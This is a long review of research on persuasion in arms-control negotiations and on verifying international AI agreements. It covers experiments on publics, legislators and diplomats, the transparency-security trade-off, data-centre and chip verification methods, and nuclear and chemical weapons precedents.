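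Ulbert and colleagues found arguing in every phase of the negotiations they studied, nearly always mixed with bargaining. They warn that this does not show that arguments influenced the results. They gave up trying to establish whether negotiators were sincere, which they thought impossible, and concluded that sincerity may not matter. A diplomat who only repeats a prepared line can block an agreement but has little chance of shaping one, so even a cynical diplomat must answer objections and seem open to a better argument. Risse calls this process "argumentative entrapment". In several of their cases, the stronger party moved towards the arguments of a weaker one.

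The possible signs of persuasion differ by stage of the negotiations. Early on, an item may reach the agenda against the wishes of powerful states. Later, those states may accept a definition of the problem other than the one they preferred. When the talks end, governments that all give the same reason for supporting the treaty have probably reached a shared view, while those that give different reasons have probably struck a compromise.

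This last test is easy to apply but not very reliable. Governments under social pressure may all recite the same approved reason. A single government can also have several reasons, as the Nixon administration did over missile defence. A safer test is to compare what a government wanted at the start of the talks with what it accepted at the end, and then check whether anything else changed in between.

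Deitelhoff (2009), in *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, argues that persuasion explains the creation of the International Criminal Court. The court requires states to give up a great deal of sovereignty for uncertain benefits, and major powers opposed it, so neither self-interest nor pressure from powerful states obviously explains its creation. She concludes that discussion during the negotiations changed how states understood their interests. But the United States still voted against the court. If AI negotiations went the same way, persuasion might produce a treaty among middle powers, without the states whose companies build the most capable models.

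### Experts who spread the idea of arms control

Persuasion can start long before governments meet. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces nuclear arms control to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a policy goal, a standard of evidence and beliefs about how something works. No leader had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so they had to rely on the experts' theories and models. Leaders today are in the same position with catastrophes caused by advanced AI. The American government chose some of the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiating, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The experts belonged to several factions, which suggests that a community need not agree on everything to have influence.

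One of them, Jerome Wiesner, recorded what changed his mind and when, which is the kind of evidence we should expect if an argument persuaded someone. He had directed the staff of the Gaither study, an American review of defence against nuclear attack, and wrote that its conclusions convinced him that nobody could really protect the population in a global nuclear war. But he was an adviser and did not make the decision.

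There is less evidence about Soviet thinking, though the Soviet position changed more. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, justified missile defences to President Johnson as weapons that protect people. Five years later Moscow signed a treaty in which it gave up nearly all of them. Adler attributes the shift to the spread of the American theory. But the shift could also be explained by fear of a race that Soviet leaders might lose, which they had new reason to feel after the US Senate agreed in 1969 to begin building an American system.

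In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista uses Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials on both sides of the Cold War. He traces how groups such as the Pugwash movement, which brought together scientists from the two blocs, influenced nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concludes that these groups were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet responses, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. Many observers think that these groups hardly mattered and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War.

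His study is useful partly because it covers such a long period. Scientists made similar arguments to every Soviet leader after Stalin, but policy changed only at certain moments. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, within months of taking office, and kept to the halt until early 1987 although the United States went on testing. The halt was a sacrifice, and it was not part of a trade. The scientists may well have persuaded him, but the change of leadership would explain the timing equally well. Their arguments probably worked only with a leader who was already looking for them.

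Evangelista also links outsiders' influence to how a state is organised. Few outsiders could reach the top of the Soviet system, but a leader who accepted their advice could impose it. After 1991, outsiders had easier access to Russia's leaders but less influence. If this holds elsewhere, an argument about AI may take longer to reach the leadership in Beijing than in Washington, but have more effect once it does.

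### Agreement without a change of mind

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, offers an explanation of arms control agreements that doesn't require any government to change its mind about weapons. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that rivals who could gain from mutual restraint agree to it more often during political volatility, such as a succession or a scandal, when foreign observers become less sure that a state will behave as it did before.

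Suppose a state gains 5 from restraint if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival secretly cheats. If the state is 90 per cent sure that the rival will cheat, the deal has an expected value of −8.5, so the state refuses. If upheaval in the rival's capital lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, the expected value is still negative, at −2.5. Suppose inspections then impose a loss of 1 but reduce the loss from cheating to 2. At 50 per cent the deal is now worth 0.5, so the state signs. At 90 per cent it would be worth −2.3 even with inspections. Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", states that used to trust each other enough for informal restraint become less sure, and write a formal agreement with light reporting.

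Vaynman's opening example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. That September, Reagan's officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers had written memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections. The memos show that the advisers noticed this volatility, but not that it affected the decision, and Vaynman concedes that there are few precise accounts of the Soviet leaders' thinking.

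If domestic upheaval can lead rivals to cooperate, the United States and China could reach an agreement on AI after an upheaval in either country, even if the arguments for it had not changed in years, and campaigners would still credit their arguments. Internal government papers about the rival's domestic politics would support the upheaval explanation, while papers about the danger of AI would suggest that the arguments had persuaded the government.

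### Experiments on the public

Historical cases cannot show what a government would have done without hearing an argument. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears the argument, but most study ordinary citizens.

Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested messages against a treaty. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons outright, and the US government has tried to discredit it. The sample was 1,219 Americans. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, re-ran the analysis, found no serious errors and reported these effects on support for joining the treaty:

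| Message against the treaty | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The treaty has weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 |
| The United States needs the weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 |
| A cue about the views of a social group | −10.4 |
| The treaty undermines the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 |

The standard errors are about 4.5 points, so the last effect is borderline. None of the messages much changed people's views of nuclear weapons in general. Security arguments can thus turn people against a particular agreement without changing their values. Opponents will probably answer the shared-security argument for an AI treaty by saying that the treaty would be unsafe and impossible to verify, and both replies seem to work.

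In an older experiment, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, tested arguments about an AI arms race on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes three short news articles. One urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. Since the Hawking article carried the same warning, the effect may have come from the messenger, the wording or chance. No article did much to raise support for cooperating with China. Most respondents already weakly favoured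 cooperation, often along with more military investment.

More recent work on autonomous weapons shows a similar pattern. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion changed when respondents imagined that another country was building them. *AI on the Battlefield?* tested this on 2,500 Americans. News that rivals or allies were developing such weapons raised support for them, but competition from other countries made no difference to support for global limits. People evidently see no contradiction in supporting both the weapons and limits on them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in much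 the same way in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

These studies mostly measure opposition to a weapon. To find out what kind of rules people want, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. Proposals that put safety before innovation had a 12-point advantage, about four times the advantage of international over national rules. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. But respondents in the two countries that matter most did not share that preference. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

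Other American surveys found more support for international rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that respondents who rated American dominance in AI as very important still preferred multinational and public-private governance. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports bipartisan support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Support varies with the wording of the question, though. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight versions of the question, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models.

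Such surveys give some evidence of what voters would tolerate. If most Americans already favour a ban and their government does not, a lack of public support may not be the obstacle.

### Experiments on legislators and negotiators

A few researchers have run experiments on officials. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story about technological competition or ethics, and others gave expert information on one of those themes. The control email gave only background on the think tank. Compared with the control, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories increased it by 34 per cent. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams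 after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Legislators were equally interested in both themes.

Engagement here meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, a smaller step than making a statement. The experiment shows that a security story can get a legislator's attention, but no better than a story about civil rights. Securitisation theory, which studies how officials come to treat an issue as an emergency, suggests that this attention may lead to controls on the rival instead of restraint. The emails were also sent when AI policy looked bipartisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, examines whether that is changing.

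An experiment can also measure positions directly. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills before a southern state legislature and met about 75 of its members. He provided the information at random to see whether it changed their positions. This comes much closer to measuring persuasion than counting clicks does. But diplomats, unlike state legislators, cannot vote as they like.

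The nearest evidence on diplomats is from climate policy. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues report an experiment with 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. Each participant estimated how much the world would warm by 2100, saw the range of forecasts from the main climate models for a given path of emissions, and estimated again. About 19 per cent adopted the forecasts almost exactly and 61 per cent moved towards them, but on average the new estimates stayed closer to participants' earlier beliefs than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students moved further towards the forecasts. Negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than the other policymakers.

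Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may hesitate, consciously or not, to report beliefs that differ from their country's position, though they could not rule out other explanations. If they are right, the people AI campaigners most often address at UN meetings are among the hardest to persuade. The question in Paris also had a scientific answer. How much an AI treaty would reduce the risk of war is far more open to dispute, so a negotiator can more easily find a reason to keep to the official view.

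A diplomat persuaded by an argument still needs new instructions to change her country's vote. A handful of people in the capital write those instructions, and researchers cannot randomly choose which of them hear an argument. Unlike a survey respondent who reads a single message, these people also hear replies from defence ministries and companies with a stake in the outcome. For AI, then, the most telling public sign that an argument had worked would be a delegation beginning to accept text it had blocked for years, with no new leader, new threat or side deal to explain the change.

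## Whether restraint can be checked without exposing secrets

The shared-security argument also assumes that each state can see whether the others comply. In September 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said that verification had been possible with the Soviet Union but would be impossible with China: "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, 2026, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*).

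Rivals seldom let each other's inspectors go wherever they like, though doing so could in principle remove all doubt about compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn about the permitted ones, including where they are and how to destroy them. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, and secure enough that the inspecting state would not rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

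### When a deal works without inspections

In their model, two states bargain over some disputed issues, round after round. One of them may secretly try to build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, can respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which cost both states something. Under a deal, the monitor makes concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. If the monitor has only its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible if and only if

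δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one.
- λ is the chance that one round of secret investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an investment.
- k is what a round of investment costs.
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain by keeping the deal instead of returning to arming or war.
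- W is what the cheating state can expect from a conflict once it has the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of getting the weapon times the advantage it brings, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat stands to lose. The monitor can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance. It withdraws the reward if the weapon works, because the owner then reveals it to bargain, or if the monitor detects the attempt before the weapon works.

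Suppose that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.05, S = 0.8 and W − V = 3. The temptation to cheat is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.49. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating is only 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20, so the state would cheat and the monitor would offer no deal. A 61 per cent chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating.

A smaller prize makes this much easier. If W − V were 2, a 29 per cent chance would be enough. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter less to a state whose rival has a hundred. They also expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian product.

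### How inspections can undo the gain

If spies and satellites detect too little, the state can admit inspectors. Some values that fit the example show what may go wrong. The disputed issues are worth 1 in each round, or 10 over all future rounds at δ = 0.9. Without a deal the two states fight, and the monitor can expect 6.2 and its rival 3. The remaining 0.8 is the surplus that a deal would save. With the new weapon, the rival could expect 6 instead of 3.

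Suppose inspectors would detect cheating 90 per cent of the time, so that secret cheating is no longer worthwhile. Each state can still abandon the deal openly. The inspected state can expel the inspectors and arm, which is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.19. The monitoring state can wait a round, then attack using what its inspectors saw. A deal has to leave both states at least as well off as these alternatives would.

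If the inspections improve the monitor's prospects in war only from 6.2 to 6.3, and worsen its rival's by the same amount, attacking is worth 0.9 × 6.3 = 5.67 to the monitor. With the 1 at stake in the present round, the two states need 5.67 + 3.19 + 1 = 9.86, which is less than the 10 available. If the inspections raise the monitor's prospects to 6.6, the states need 10.13, and no division of the 10 will satisfy both. The inspected state then refuses inspections even if it never meant to cheat, and the monitor cannot tell whether it refused in order to hide cheating.

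### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The United States had missed much of Iraq's earlier nuclear programme and could not confirm the suspension from outside, so it needed inspectors in Saddam Hussein's palaces and in the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons work. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, while the CIA was backing attempts to overthrow him and had infiltrated inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime, and almost all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors occurred at sites like these. The United States mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. But Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended,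 so fear of American spying was not its only reason for obstructing inspectors.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary". Land and air forces could expand quickly, because conscripts could soon become soldiers and factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, as they had in defeated Germany. Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and if France saw this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

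During the Cold War, a change in the inspection plan helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles in 1987. Negotiators had begun discussing the missiles in 1980, but satellites could not reliably follow those on mobile launchers. Washington proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. Its later plan gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of the others.

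The British evidence is the strongest because ministers and admirals were writing to each other in private. The 1987 treaty is harder to interpret because Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, and Vaynman has since explained the same treaty by political upheaval in both capitals. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off was only one of the things that kept the races going.

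### Which technologies are hardest to limit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by the technology's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. When distinguishability is low, states need closer monitoring to notice a violation. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing also sees many others.

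| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles since 1970, with several kinds of checks | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Examples: nuclear material, chemical weapons |
| **Many uses** | States avoid inspections or restrict them. Examples: warships, aircraft, tanks | "Dead zone": inspections are necessary but reveal too much. Examples: cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

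They collected 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so there were 29 episodes in all. For each episode, they looked for agreements, failed negotiations, and signs that either problem had shaped the outcome. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral, and none contradicts it. The same two people devised the theory and graded the cases, which makes the result less impressive.

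The dead zone contains only five episodes: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and satellites since 1970. The only agreement states reached was the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt to limit motor vehicles, so the absence of a treaty there is weak evidence of what would have happened if states had wanted one.

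Vaynman and Volpe's history of missile talks also complicates Coe and Vaynman's explanation. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in the 1970s they agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the missiles. Early Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the nuclear missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments can make a technology easier to verify by how they design and deploy it.

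### The anti-satellite talks

Satellites moved in the opposite direction. In the 1960s each satellite did one recognisable job, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit with no provision for verifying this. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to one another and dock, and a craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Over the same period, armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites.

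The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first talks, Soviet negotiators wanted the planned American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that it was a civilian vehicle, but struggled to find a way for Moscow to check. They also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that inspections of American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk".

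Vaynman and Volpe argue that worsening relations cannot explain the failure of the satellite talks. The two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making little progress, and accepted elaborate missile inspections in 1987, while the last round of those talks was failing. The comparison is good evidence that technology mattered. But a government may also cite verification problems because it wants to keep the weapon. In 1983 Reagan announced a programme of missile defences, some of them in space, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons could have restricted. Sacks's remark about China raises the same doubt, since he also opposes a slowdown for competitive reasons.

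### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable problems, because a rival could tell a military system from a civilian one only by examining its inner workings. Since states will use AI throughout their armed forces and economies, such an inspection could reveal weaknesses in many other systems. Much the same reasons later led Vaynman and Volpe to propose an AI cartel.

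Applying the study's findings to AI is an extrapolation, because AI is not one of its 24 technologies. The study excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. It argues that including them would have strengthened its results, since most would fall in the dead zone and states have never limited them by treaty. But it concedes that states had little to gain from limiting them. If AI can cause disasters that leading states fear, it differs greatly from electricity in this respect.

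Their forecast is most persuasive for rules that depend on what software is for, such as a ban on using a model to select targets. It is weaker for a ceiling on computing power, which covers civilian and military work alike, so an inspector needs to know only the size of a training run, not its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, when the powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell lorries from military transport. The obstacle would have been the economic loss, and a low ceiling on AI training has the same drawback.

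Another option, suggested by Vaynman and Volpe, is to limit what states do with a technology instead of what they possess, as CNAS's rule for warships would. Other states could then respond only after the damage was done, which may be tolerable for a reckless drone but not for a system that escapes human control. Foreign observers also can't see some behaviour, such as whether an officer approved a missile strike. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment to human control that the two leaders made in November 2026 will work.

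### Checking data centres in layers

Since 2023, researchers have tried to design checks that reveal whether a state is complying and little else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. It divides the problem into four questions: whether the declared computing produced the models and outputs that the owner claims, whether those models have the properties the rules require, whether known data centres did any undeclared computing, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat undetected.

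| Layer | What it could detect | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from the declaration, using records the chip keeps | Designs that a determined state cannot defeat, from a supplier both sides trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Suitable taps and methods to analyse what they collect |
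| Sensors such as power meters, with re-runs of declared work | Computing that the owner left out | Good estimates of how much power each kind of work should use |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about, including hidden sites | Ready to use, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Ready to use, but a good liar may pass |
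| National intelligence | Anything spies can reach, including hidden sites | In use already, but hard to prove to others |

Inspectors can use sensors and re-runs to account for how a site's chips were used. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and a forbidden training run needs 700,000 chip-hours. In 30 days the site has 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares what the site ran, and inspectors repeat a random sample of that work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared work accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, only 300,000 remain, which is too little for the forbidden run. After three such months, however, the unexplained hours add up to 900,000, and the owner could have completed the run in parts. The accounts therefore have to be accurate over the whole life of an agreement.

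Ideally the inspecting state learns only whether the accounts balance, much as the sensor at the Soviet factory detected only banned missiles. This would ease the trade-off considerably, but most of the equipment does not exist. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

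Work since then has produced more measurements and designs than finished systems. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. This is attractive because neither side would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with.

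Location is easier to check. A trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive, and rates asking a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips as fairly invasive. Governments could test such methods on export controls first and use them later for an agreement. They would have to protect the secret key each chip uses to identify itself, because a thief could use it to fake the chip's location.

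On-site inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now. Scher and Thiergart add that access can often substitute for missing devices, so an agreement would be feasible soon if governments wanted it enough. But the only strong checks available today are the ones that reveal the most to inspectors, and a data centre may hold customers' data, unreleased models and military work on neighbouring machines.

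Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and keep few state secrets there. Governments could move toward this by keeping military computing in separate buildings, but they would then have to decide whether inspectors may enter those. A trusted third party could also inspect the sites, provided neither side can infiltrate it as the CIA did with inspectors in Iraq. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, recommend developing verification tools in ways that both countries can trust. They say that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more research and testing.

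### Hidden chips

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. They measure a site's size in H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building, so satellites can usually find it. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

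These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They caution that the 10,000-chip threshold comes from one open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

This is a serious gap for a strict limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 per cent of that rate, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three days, and 1,000 would do so in about a month. Evidently for this reason, the treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, but satellites cannot find groups that small.

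Tracking chips from the factory would be easier. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for those made before the agreement. About 20 million advanced AI chips already exist, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave something like a million unaccounted for.

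### Why growing computing power sets a deadline

As algorithms improve, a ceiling on computing power has to be lowered, and it may become too low to enforce. Restricting research on algorithms, as the draft treaty would, could slow this, but people can do such research on a few machines and in their heads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, some aimed at covert projects.

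Growth in computing power also limits how long a pause can last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates this limit for two countries, one of which starts six months behind the other. If the follower secretly continued from the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so an attempt that began after 24 months would take 5.74 months. Because the leader then has less time to notice and respond, both countries must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring starts to cost more than they gain from the pause after 18.9 months. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the limit moves to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead moves it to 31.8 months. A well-known proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,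 would have the United States and China pause for five years.

The formula for a deal without inspections shows the same effect. More computing power raises λ, the chance that a secret effort succeeds before anyone reacts. If λ in the earlier example rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the monitor needs an 82 per cent chance of detection instead of about 60. At 0.30, even certain detection is not enough. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that no state can arm much before its rival responds. That assumption was reasonable for battleships but may not hold for AI if a few weeks of secret work can bring a decisive lead.

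Gan's estimates of how many months a pause could last depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. A cap on chip production, for example, would lengthen the pause, though it would also hold back civilian uses. But the model counts only the money and equipment that monitoring requires, and including what inspectors might learn would shorten the pause. If the cost of monitoring doubles in the model, the two countries cannot sustain a pause even at the start. Losing secrets to inspectors could easily be as great a burden as that added cost.

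## What led governments to restrain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Advocates of AI rules often answer doubts about verification by pointing out that governments restrained nuclear, biological and chemical weapons despite distrusting each other, with inspectors in some cases and without them in others. How encouraging this is for AI regulation depends on why they did it.

### When a past treaty is evidence about AI

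A treaty on one technology helps predict how governments will treat another only if the conditions that led them to sign it still hold. The fact that both technologies are dangerous is not enough. For instance, if the United States gave up biological weapons because it already had nuclear ones, its decision is poor evidence of how a government would treat a weapon for which it has no substitute.

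Studying only successful treaties can overstate the effect of warnings about a common danger. Many treaties open with such warnings, but if negotiators also gave them in talks that collapsed, the warnings alone cannot explain why other talks succeeded. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, therefore compared one American-Soviet success with two failures. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air, and Moscow refused two weeks later. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing, but they could not agree on how to verify a permanent ban, and the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. The success was a bargain of 1964–66 over nuclear weapons in NATO, which opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaders feared nuclear war throughout this period. McDonnell concludes that cooperation is more likely when neither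 side expects to fall behind because of it, when leaders think years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. Three cases from the early Cold War are weak evidence for a general rule, though Grieco's work on relative gains points to much the same conclusion.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She lists the usual objections that AI is too different, from its many civilian uses to the lack of agreement about its dangers, but thinks they overlook what many of these works are doing. A writer can borrow the concept of deterrence, or learn from an institution that failed, without supposing that AI resembles a bomb. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it does not support the claim that security arguments will move governments because they did so before, since that is a claim about causes.

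Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz rely on the nuclear case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* partly because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could verify. They also choose it because AI researchers already have intuitions about it, though that does not make the comparison more accurate. They concede that nuclear weapons needed large physical plants and developed over decades, whereas AI may have changed by the time diplomats finish a text. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) warns that leaders who describe AI as an arms race intensify the competition, although he thinks Cold War ideas about reciprocal restraint are still useful.

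Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on their work for the CNAS study, divides the conditions for arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, by which they mean cruelty, harm to bystanders, and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can follow it and check that others do, and how many states must agree.

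Lamberth and Scharre illustrate desirability by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states have outlawed only chemical weapons across the board, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable.

Restraint can break down because of a loophole or an accident. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that delivered poison gas, so Germany could claim to be within the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. In 1940 Britain and Germany were still avoiding each other's cities when German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. In such cases, a rule's legal status mattered less than reciprocity, the expectation that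 a rival will answer a violation in kind. James Morrow, whose study of 48 wars Lamberth and Scharre cite, found that a violation by one side nearly always led to violations by the other.

A weapon's low value may explain why states agreed to a treaty, but that explanation can't be tested if the only evidence of low value is that they gave the weapon up. Private records from before the decision can provide independent evidence of how much they valued it.

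### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The shared-security argument for controlling nuclear weapons predates the weapons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control before the bomb was ready. They recorded their refusal in a secret note that September and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

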